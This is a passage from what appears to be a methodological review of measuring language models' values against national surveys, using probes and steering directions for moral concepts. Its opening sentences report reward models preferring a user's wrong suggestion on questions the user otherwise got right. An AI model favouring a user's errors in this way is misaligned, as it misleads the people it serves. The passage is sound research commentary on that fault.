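The same study tested reward models for a stylistic fault, preferring a user's wrong suggestion on questions they otherwise got right. Two of the models were similar in size and came from the same developer and training pipeline. The one built on Llama preferred the wrong suggestion 31% of the time, and the one built on Qwen did so 24% of the time. A third model, also built on Llama but trained by a different developer, did so 58% of the time. The later training seems to have affected this fault more than the starting model did,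 though three models are too few to establish a rule.

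## Placing models on maps of national values

The studies that found reward models ranking "freedom" or "love" highest had no representative sample of people to compare them with. Social surveys provide such samples. For decades, survey organisations have asked thousands of people in dozens of countries the same questions about religion, politics and family life. Since 2023, researchers have put many of these questions to language models and measured how far the models' answers are from those of people in each country. This is a fairly direct test of whether models' values match a population's, but it covers only the answers models give to a questionnaire.

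### From US polls to world surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, began with the United States. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Their measure turns the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers into a score:

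match = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (number of answers − 1)

Scores are averaged over all the questions, and a score of 1 would be a perfect match. Each of the 60 groups matched the overall public better than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

OpenAI's models matched the public less closely after training on human feedback. The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while the later versions were closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and more education. The latter groups resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, so the models may have moved towards their annotators and away from the population. However, OpenAI had not disclosed who labelled the data for the models in the study.

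Part of the drop comes from how the measure scores a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose that 40% of people choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four scores 0.83, although it has learned nothing about opinion, while a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. The real scores follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, scored 0.80 with liberals and 0.81 with conservatives. Text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback and usually put nearly all its probability on one answer, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives. It was therefore closer to liberals than to conservatives, but not as close to liberals as ada was.

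Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries. They gave 2,556 questions from Pew's global polls and the World Values Survey to one model from Anthropic, their employer. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two sets of percentages but ignores any order among the answers. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers more similar to those of people in the countries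 where these languages are spoken.

Most of the people who gave feedback for Anthropic's model were North American. But Durmus and colleagues found that varying the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. That suggests that the lean came from the general text, whereas the change in OpenAI's models suggests that it came from the feedback. The two companies trained their models differently, so both explanations could be right.

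In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations with answers from OpenAI's GPT, which they sampled 1,000 times for each question. They measured GPT's similarity to each nation by correlating its average answers with those of the nation's people. Similarity fell as a nation's cultural distance from the US grew. Across the 49 nations with a measure of distance, the correlation between distance and similarity was −0.70, which is the correlation that later work cites most often. Atari and colleagues describe the model's psychology as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

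The "Western" part of that label is hard to separate from the rest. Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with national income per person and with the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for each), so the model may resemble people in rich countries more than people in Western ones. A second test compared how GPT and people group things. Given shampoo, hair and beard, Western respondents tend to pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. GPT's pairings were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

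In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. They asked each model the ten survey questions behind the map, then measured its distance from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they differed on the traditional-secular axis.

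Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance to the countries from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of them. Its distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

### Newer models and the distance from every country

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, the largest such comparison so far. It converted the answers into scores on the ten Schwartz values instead of using the cultural map. The distance between two groups combines the gap between their average scores with the difference in how widely their members vary. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even their nearest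 country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the gap between averages.

A model can be closest to a Western country in the earlier results and still be unlike every country, in which case calling its values Finnish or American would overstate the resemblance. Atari and colleagues had already found signs of this. GPT was closest to Western countries on the two patterns of answers that explained the most variation (34% together), but it was an outlier on the third and fourth, which a two-axis map leaves out.

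Comparing the models' distances with those between countries probably makes the models look more unusual than they are, though. Country averages are closer together than individuals are, because opposite views within a country cancel out. Zhang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.527 between individuals, compared with 0.484 between the two most dissimilar countries. A person with ordinary views could therefore be farther from every country than any two countries are from each other. But many models are unusual even compared with individuals. The commercial models they list, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were on average 0.98 from the global average.

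The difference in setting may also explain some of the gap. Each model answered 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios, apparently every combination of four social pressures, such as economic hardship, at five levels each, while the people surveyed were interviewed in the ordinary way.

In newer work, changing the language also does not seem to remove the lean toward WEIRD countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral judgments in several languages with national survey data. The judgments varied with the language, but they still matched WEIRD countries best, and the variation did not reproduce the moral differences between countries.

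### How easily the answers change

These comparisons all assume that a model's answers to a questionnaire reflect something lasting about it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked whether answers stay the same when the format changes (stability), whether a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts its agreement on others (extrapolation), and whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country (steerability).

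For stability, they took 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection, each with four ordered answers and data from 15 countries. They changed only the presentation:

1. The options ran either from, say, "very important" down to "not at all important", or the other way round.
2. The model had to reply either with an option's number or with its full text.
3. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far each change of format moved them.
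4. They compared these shifts with 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries' answers.

The shifts often exceeded 0.114. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a shift of that size would result if about a third of the answers moved by one step. Reversing the order of the options could thus move a model further than a typical country is from the average of the 15. Khan and colleagues did not test people on the same changes, and the order of the options affects people's answers too, so the experiment does not show that models are less stable than human respondents.

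Leaving out an option can affect a model's answers even more than changing the order of the options. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences when they offered four options with no neutral one. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. The neutral answers may be a trained response to a sensitive question, and the forced choices still show which countries the model picks when it has to choose. But the forced choices alone don't show that the model would produce such a ranking unprompted.

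In the extrapolation test, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from only one or two of those dimensions. They did hardly better than chance, both with the answers models gave on behalf of the countries and with the countries' real scores. One or two dimensions evidently summarize a culture poorly.

Their steerability result is less favourable to the models than Tao and colleagues'. When a prompt asked the models to answer as people from a particular country would, the distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between one country's people and another's. After the researchers optimised the prompt on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. By this measure, a country's neighbours would still represent its people better than a model would. The human figures are presumably national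 averages, since the dataset holds only country-level results, so the comparison also favours countries over anything that answers as an individual. The two studies are compatible if naming a country moves most models in the right direction but not far enough. The improvement with the optimised prompt suggests that a poor prompt caused much of the first failure.

How a researcher extracts a model's answers can reverse the conclusion. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and calculated the mean squared difference between their answers and national averages. In English, when Mistral 7B reasoned before each answer and Libovický sampled its replies at random, the difference from US respondents was 0.022. This is about the same as the difference between some Western countries, though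 the US and the UK differ by only 0.009. When the model always produced its most probable next word instead, the difference from US respondents was 0.188, almost three times the difference of 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

### Comparing noise with signal

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much this instability affects a model's place on the cultural map. They put Tao and colleagues' ten questions to 12 models and built the map from 88 countries. Each model answered under 30 wordings, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "an average human being" or "a typical person") with three tones. The neutral prompts only announced a survey question, the friendly ones invited the model to share its thoughts, and the combative ones told it to be direct and decisive. They also repeated one wording ten times with different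 random seeds to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

They then calculated a ratio for each model and question from three standard deviations:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across seeds + variation across wordings) / variation between models

The variation between models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. For example, one question asks respondents to rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. Gemma 2 2B's answers had a standard deviation of 1.62 across seeds and 1.52 across wordings. The standard deviation of the 12 models' averages was 1.90, so the ratio is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90, or 1.65. A ratio above 1 means a single answer cannot reliably distinguish the model from the average of all the models.

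Three of the 120 model-question pairs have no ratio because of refusals. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the other 117 pairs (42%). The positions below are averages over the ten neutral wordings.

| Model | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular (+) | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
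| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not placed | not placed | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | not placed | not placed | 4 of 9 |

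Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, even though each position was an average over ten wordings. That is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11 units. Statements such as "this model is closest to Finland" are therefore too precise for at least some models, unless they hold across several tones.

The lean towards self-expression is more robust. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in that half of the map, whether their developers were American, French or Chinese. Mistral scored 3.66 and would have stayed in that half even after a shift of 2.4 units in the least favourable direction. The friendly and combative tones tended to push models further towards self-expression. The weakest case is Gemma 2 2B, which is only half a unit above the average of the 88 countries (0.38). The models have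 no common position on the other axis.

Leaving out models that declined some questions could make the rest look more uniform than models in general. Llama 3.1 8B declined questions about whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, declined one about how proud it was of its nationality. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer with a neutral value, as an illustration, the model scored about 0.5, close to the average country. They argue that AceGPT and the Chinese models are evidence against training data as the explanation for the lean, since none of them moved towards the people it was built for. That argument is weak because they asked every question in English, and because Chinese developers also train on a lot of English text.

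#### What the ratio leaves out

The signal in this ratio is the spread between models, not between countries, so a panel of models that all lean the same way can fail the test even if the lean is real.

Suppose that models asked how justifiable homosexuality is all give average answers close to 8.5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between models. If each model's answers vary by 0.6 across seeds and wordings, the ratio of this noise to the spread between models is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Now suppose that countries average 5 on the same question, with a standard deviation of 2. The models are 3.5 points above the average country, a gap much larger than the noise. Dividing the noise by the spread between countries instead gives a ratio of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. Using the spread between models can also make the ratio misleadingly low, because adding one model with bizarre answers increases that spread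 and lowers the ratio for all the others.

The 49 failures are thus good evidence that we often cannot tell models apart from a single answer, but they are not evidence against a Western lean. Averaging over many wordings removes much of the noise in single answers. It does not remove the effect of tone if all the wordings have the same tone, so the 2.4-unit shift is a more serious problem for the map than the 42%.

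Passing the test proves little about a model's values, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. Qwen2.5 3B passed on all ten questions, yet its answers were so secular that its position was beyond the top edge of their plot of the 88 countries. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliability (getting the same result again) from validity (measuring what the test is meant to measure). They also ask whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a person. That is doubtful for some of the ten questions. A model has no nationality to be proud of, so its steady answer to the question about national pride may only reflect what it has learned about how people tend to reply.

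### Why a matching average is not a matching range

Even a reliable position on the map is only an average. If half of a country's people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answer 10, the average is 5.5. A model that always answers 5 or 6 closely matches that average, even though nobody in the country gave either answer.

The opposite failure is to give everyone the majority's view. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, even on questions that divide people. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with only the most common answer in each political group, instead of the group's full range of answers, it closely resembled liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. A researcher who looked only at the most common answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well.

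Telling a model whose opinions to give can replace one unrepresentative answer with another. Durmus and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model raised that probability to 73.9%. It gave 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose, so the prompt produced a stereotype that was wrong even about which of the two views is more common.

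Later work suggests that the problem persists. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the people of any country did. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models shrink the differences between people's well-being while largely preserving how well-being varies with social and economic position. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) uses data from the European Social Survey and concludes that simulated respondents reflect a model's assumptions about their country rather than individual attitudes. A simulation could therefore get the difference between rich and poor, or between two countries, roughly right and still underestimate how much people within each group disagree.

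More variation in a model's answers is not always better, because some of it is the noise that Nguyen and Ahmad count against a model. A model that answered at random could reproduce a country's split on every question taken separately. But people's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is also more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. As a way to tell noise from meaningful variation, Libovický treated each conversation with a model as one respondent and checked whether the answers were correlated as they are among people.

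Mistral 7B did badly on this test with the settings that had brought it so close to the US averages. Its pattern of correlations was a distance of 1.62 from that of US respondents, while the human populations in the study were only 0.64 to 0.95 from one another. Its answers also tended to be more strongly correlated than people's, as if each simulated respondent followed a simpler ideology. Chance may account for some of the excess, because correlations look stronger when they come from a limited number of conversations than from a thousand or more people. But the settings that gave Mistral its best match on averages gave it a worse match on correlations than answering without reasoning did (1.17). Tuning a model to a country's average answers could therefore make its simulated citizens less like real ones.

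## How moral and value concepts are organised inside models and in people

A model's survey answers show only indirectly how its values fit together, and they can change with the wording of the questions. Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it treats loyalty and authority, for example, as two related concerns or as one. Models and people differ structurally if they relate such concerns differently.

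Most of this research starts from moral foundations theory or from Schwartz's ten values, since both predict which concerns belong together. Moral foundations theory groups care and fairness as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind people into communities. Versions that include liberty group it with care and fairness.

### Concept directions and linear probes

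As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A small model may have 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list. A number rarely means anything by itself, but researchers can compare the lists that different texts produce.

The simplest way to find a concept in them is to subtract averages. For loyalty, a researcher collects sentences about loyalty and betrayal, along with some comparison sentences, and calculates:

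direction = average activations for loyalty − average activations for the comparison

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for loyalty and (1, 1) for the comparison. The difference is (2, 0), which researchers scale to a length of 1 to get the direction (1, 0). To score a new text, they multiply its activations by the direction, number by number, and add up the results. A text with activations of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5, while one with (0.5, 4) scores 0.5.

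A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input:

probability that the text concerns loyalty = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labelled examples. The weights also form a direction. Subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of text, while a probe gives more weight to the differences that best separate them. Neither method can separate a concept from something that always accompanies it. If every loyalty sentence mentioned a football team, both directions would partly represent football.

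A good probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it is running, and check whether its answers change.

### Directions for five moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied the subtraction method to seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They started with a standard set of one-sentence moral scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They then used a language model to write more in the same style, for a total of more than 200 per moral foundation. The comparison scenes described breaches of social convention.

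The team then scored Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by moral foundation. If the loyalty direction captures what people mean by loyalty, posts labelled "loyalty" should score higher on it than posts without moral content. They did in every base model, and the same was true of the other four foundations. Yu and colleagues conclude that models encode moral concepts in a way that is "isomorphic to human judgment", meaning it has the same structure.

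The separation is too weak to support that conclusion. AUC was above 0.55 in every case, and the median across the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Guessing would give 0.50. The guard models that barely separated hateful from harmless sentences in Arabic and Hindi scored 0.54 to 0.59.

Even these figures overstate the separation. For each model and foundation, the team reported the layer with the largest separation, after excluding layers where posts about the foundation typically scored below non-moral ones. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in a third of layers. Choosing the best of dozens of layers on the same posts used to calculate the final figure would produce some separation even if the directions were useless.

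The test was also hard, because Reddit posts are messier than one-sentence scenes and the score uses only the activations at the end of each post. The result shows that directions built from textbook examples carry over slightly to ordinary writing, and a better method might find that they carry over more.

Later training increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The increases are more convincing than the decreases, because the team compared the models at the layer where each base model had done best, which favours the base model. The directions already separated the posts in base models, so they probably come from general text, as the reward models' preferences for "freedom" or "love" seem to.

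Steering gave clearer results. Yu and colleagues pushed the models' activations along each direction and had the models answer a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily with the size of the push. A push one-fifth the size of the activations raised scores by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and by less than 0.1 in its base version. The directions therefore affect how models answer moral questions, but a direction can do that without matching people's concept.

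### How the foundations relate to one another

A model that separates each moral foundation from non-moral text may not separate the foundations from each other, because all five directions could simply be detecting moral language. When Yu and colleagues compared the foundations in pairs, loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in all 14 models. The gap between them was at most 0.27 standard deviations, and only 0.06 in one model. If the scores are normally distributed, those gaps correspond to AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.52.

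*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses probes to study six moral foundations, including liberty, in three AI2 base models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, with one moral and one neutral sentence in each pair. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on only 16 test sentences each.

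The cosine similarity between the probes' directions is more informative. It averaged 0.26 in the smallest model, so the directions were related but not all the same. Six probes for non-moral concepts, such as tense, topic and grammatical correctness, averaged 0.013.

That contrast is less striking than it looks, because care and fairness are both moral concerns, while tense and topic are largely unrelated. Six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of sport, would be a fairer comparison. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part of the directions could reflect emotion instead of morality. The cosines also depend on how the pairs were built. When the non-moral probes all used the same set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure.

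Neither study found the theory's two groups. The last column below gives cosines from one middle layer of Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, where the average over all 15 pairs was 0.26.

| Prediction of the theory | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness is closer to care than to authority | True of 2 models | Care 0.26, authority 0.29 |
| Loyalty is close to authority | True of all 14, which almost merge them | 0.33, the highest of any pair |
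| Sanctity is close to loyalty and authority | Sanctity stands apart in 12 models | Loyalty 0.24, authority 0.30 |

The two studies used different models, texts and methods, yet both found fairness nearer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues suggest that this comes from training that rewards compliance. Base models also show the pattern, so instruction tuning cannot be the only cause.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested the two groups statistically, but the test could not have reached significance. It compares the theory's grouping with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations from six, but only 10 distinct divisions, because choosing care, fairness and liberty produces the same two groups as choosing the other three. Even if the theory's division had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, which is the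 lowest possible and still above the usual limit of 0.05.

The results were not close to that limit. The theory's division ranked no higher than fourth of the ten at any layer of the smallest model. At the layer in the table, cosines averaged 0.265 within the theory's groups and 0.260 between them. A small effect remains possible, but these figures give no evidence of one.

Care and sanctity were the most common pairing, clustering together at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, whether of people from harm or of sacred things from degradation. However, some pair had to be the most common, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, so clustering at 10 layers is much weaker evidence than 10 independent results would be. In most of Yu and colleagues' models, sanctity was far from everything else, including care.

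The sentences may have produced the pairing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them from a few handwritten examples, and if it described cruelty and desecration in similar words, their directions would be similar in any model that read them. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions from 30 vignettes written by people. The cosine between the model-written and human-written directions for the same foundation ranged from only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Directions for *different* foundations, computed by the same subtraction method from the model-written sentences, had an average cosine of 0.41.

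The choice of text seems to have affected the directions more than the choice of foundation did. With only five vignettes per foundation, some of the mismatch must be due to chance. But a map of a model's moral concepts will probably change if it is drawn from a different set of sentences.

The study also looked at dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of pain. If the model represented this dilemma purely as a combination of care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie entirely in the plane defined by the directions for those two foundations. On average, about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with about 4% for planes defined by two unrelated foundations. The remainder may represent the conflict itself, or only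 the fact that the dilemmas read like stories and the other sentences did not.

### Values that oppose each other in people

Schwartz's circle makes a stronger prediction than moral foundations theory because it specifies which values conflict. People who put security first tend to care less about self-direction, the freedom to choose one's own thoughts and actions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, trained a probe for each of the ten values, using pairs of texts in which a character acts for or against the value. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, neighbouring values on the circle generally had similar directions, as the theory predicts, but so did security and self-direction.

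Two values are opposed in people when those who give one high priority tend to give the other low priority, whereas opposition in the model is measured by comparing directions, each running from text that goes against a value to text that upholds it. If people generally approve of both security and self-direction, the two directions may share a component for approved behaviour and look similar despite the conflict. Researchers who study people have a related problem, because some people rate everything as important, and they correct for it by first subtracting each person's average rating. Subtracting the average of all ten directions from each one would be a comparable step, and might reveal an opposition that does not show in the raw directions.

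The example texts also affect what a probe learns. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express the value of security, "online", "digital" and "financial" were among the most frequent words only in the first set. A probe trained on these texts would partly have learned to recognise computer security. The team fixed this by having GPT-4o rewrite each text to reverse the value but keep the setting.

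Even with better texts, a direction can represent something other than the value it is named after. In a newer Llama model, the words most strongly associated with the benevolence direction were nearly all forms of "volunteer", which suggests helping strangers more than helping the family and friends Schwartz had in mind. The directions still worked well for steering. Three people judged that 79% to 87% of the steered answers put the intended value first, compared with 30% to 43% when the model was prompted to play someone with that value.

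### Value dimensions from models' own text

Another approach is to identify the values in models' writing and then work out which ones occur together. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. They gave 33 models 21 prompts about what to value and treated each of the 693 combinations of model and prompt as one respondent. They used other language models to identify the values in the answers, then used a statistical analysis to reduce those values to five dimensions: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

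Part of this resembles Schwartz's circle. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality tend to go together, and risk-taking is opposed to all three, much as people who seek stimulation tend to care less about conformity. Rationality, which covers objectivity, logic and neutrality, has no counterpart among Schwartz's ten values. It may reflect the kind of assistant developers train models to be.

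The evidence that these five dimensions suit models better than Schwartz's is mixed, and neither 
his systems nor the new one fitted well. On one measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually look for at least 0.90, the five dimensions scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On another measure, RMSEA, where lower is better, the five dimensions did slightly worse than Schwartz's systems (0.12, against 0.10 and 0.11).

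The comparison also favours the new system, because Ye and colleagues dropped values that did not fall clearly under one of their dimensions, and then used a program that measures similarity of meaning to assign the rest to Schwartz's categories. The five dimensions are not purely the models' own. The prompts told models what to value, which probably accounts for much of the variation between the 693 respondents, and the models that identified values in the answers had learned from human examples what a value is.

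### Sorting the same cards

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 35 people living in 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the top one, so nobody could rate everything as important. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two levels of randomness, and the researchers used those rankings to place the statements in the same nine columns.

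The researchers found three main viewpoints among the people, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Each statement's position on the human map depends on how highly it ranks in each viewpoint. For each model, the researchers drew a map from the differences between its ten rankings. They compared it with the human map by rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible and correlating the statements' positions, and separately by correlating the distances between statements. The table shows five of the models at the less random setting.

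| Model | Agreement between its own rankings | Match of positions | Match of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |

The best matches that any model achieved at either setting were 0.37 and 0.18. At first sight, models seem to organise values quite differently from people.

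However, the human map shows how people's views differ, while a model's map shows how repeated attempts by the same model differ. If one person sorted the cards ten times, the differences would mostly be slips and changes of mind, and a map of them would reveal little about that person's values. Qwen3 32B gave the same ranking every time, so there were no differences to map.

The scores fit this explanation, since models whose rankings varied most between attempts tended to match people best. Across the nine models with a score at the less random setting, the rank correlation between a model's consistency and how well its positions match people's is −0.75. The match therefore depends heavily on how repeatable a model's rankings are, whatever its values. A map based on differences between the twelve models would be more comparable with the human one.

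Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in a simpler comparison, which correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest 0.33, so the models' priorities were also unlike the people's. But when the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its new and earlier average rankings was only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. Ranking 140 statements in a single answer may be too unnatural a task to reveal stable priorities in some models.

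### Morals of stories

People often express values without ranking or rating anything, for example when they state the moral of a story. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels from different countries into 14 languages and had three people per language write a moral for each summary, 588 in all. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to answer as native speakers from the relevant country, wrote 392 morals for the same texts. The same two models then judged which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed.

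| Rater | Human morals that fit no value | Model morals that fit no value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Both raters placed human morals outside the theory far more often than model morals, but they disagreed about how often. Gemini had a lower threshold for saying that a moral expressed a value. The raters agreed on 85.3% of individual labels, though this may overstate their agreement if most labels were "no". They also rated morals they had written themselves, and may find values easier to recognise in their own phrasing.

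The selection of the human morals could have widened the gap. Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of them for resembling AI-generated text, to exclude participants who had used a chatbot, and collected replacements. In the most extreme case, every discarded moral expressed a Schwartz value and no replacement did. The human figure under GPT-4o would then have been about 24% with the original morals, still far above 2.6%. Under Gemini, the replacements could account for the entire gap.

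A moral that fits none of Schwartz's ten values does not necessarily express a value he left out. One reader of a Korean novel wrote "Fate takes strange paths", which is an observation about life and recommends nothing. For the same story, GPT-4o praised selfless love and sacrifice. The models and some readers may have interpreted the task differently, with the models taking "moral" to mean a lesson in good conduct and the readers taking it more broadly as the point of the story.

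The models' morals also varied less. The models referred more than people did to common values such as security and benevolence, and less to rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. GPT-4o's and Gemini's morals for the same story were more alike across languages than people's were. But people's morals also differed little by language. Their morals for the same story had an average similarity in meaning of 0.42 when the writers used different languages and 0.43 when they used the same one. Most of the variety missing from the models' morals was therefore between individuals rather than between languages, as it was in the safety ratings. The lack of variety did not seem to bother readers, who consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people.

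### Whether the theory finds the structure or creates it

A researcher can sort sentences into any five groups and calculate a direction for each, whatever the sentences in a group have in common. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for tense and topic were as accurate as those for care and loyalty, so accuracy alone does not show that the moral foundations are categories the model has formed. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the largest model's activations without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at best 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher who uses the labels can find the foundations in the activations, but the moral sentences differ mainly in other ways.

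A finer analysis by Yu and colleagues has the same problem. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features. Some features related to care seemed to respond to physical suffering, others to emotional distress. But the team had selected the features closest to each foundation's direction, so it is unsurprising that many of them fitted the foundations.

Their best evidence that the directions are more than a product of the labels comes from a questionnaire based on a different theory, Schwartz's theory of values. They steered models along a direction running from authority to care, then gave them the questionnaire. Psychologists would expect scores for universalism and benevolence to rise and scores for tradition and conformity to fall. Across 14 models and six scores, 64 of 84 changes went the expected way, but two of the six scores are averages of others,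 so the 84 changes are not all independent. On a question about political views, only four models moved in the expected direction.

Yu and colleagues also argue that their findings support several distinct moral foundations over the rival theory that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. Separating five kinds of moral post from non-moral ones cannot show which theory is right, because a single direction for harm might also separate them. Loyalty and authority nearly merge, which is evidence against five fully distinct categories, but Reblitz-Richardson's low cosines suggest there is more than one. A more decisive test would apply both theories' categories to the same texts and compare how well each set predicts the model's behaviour.

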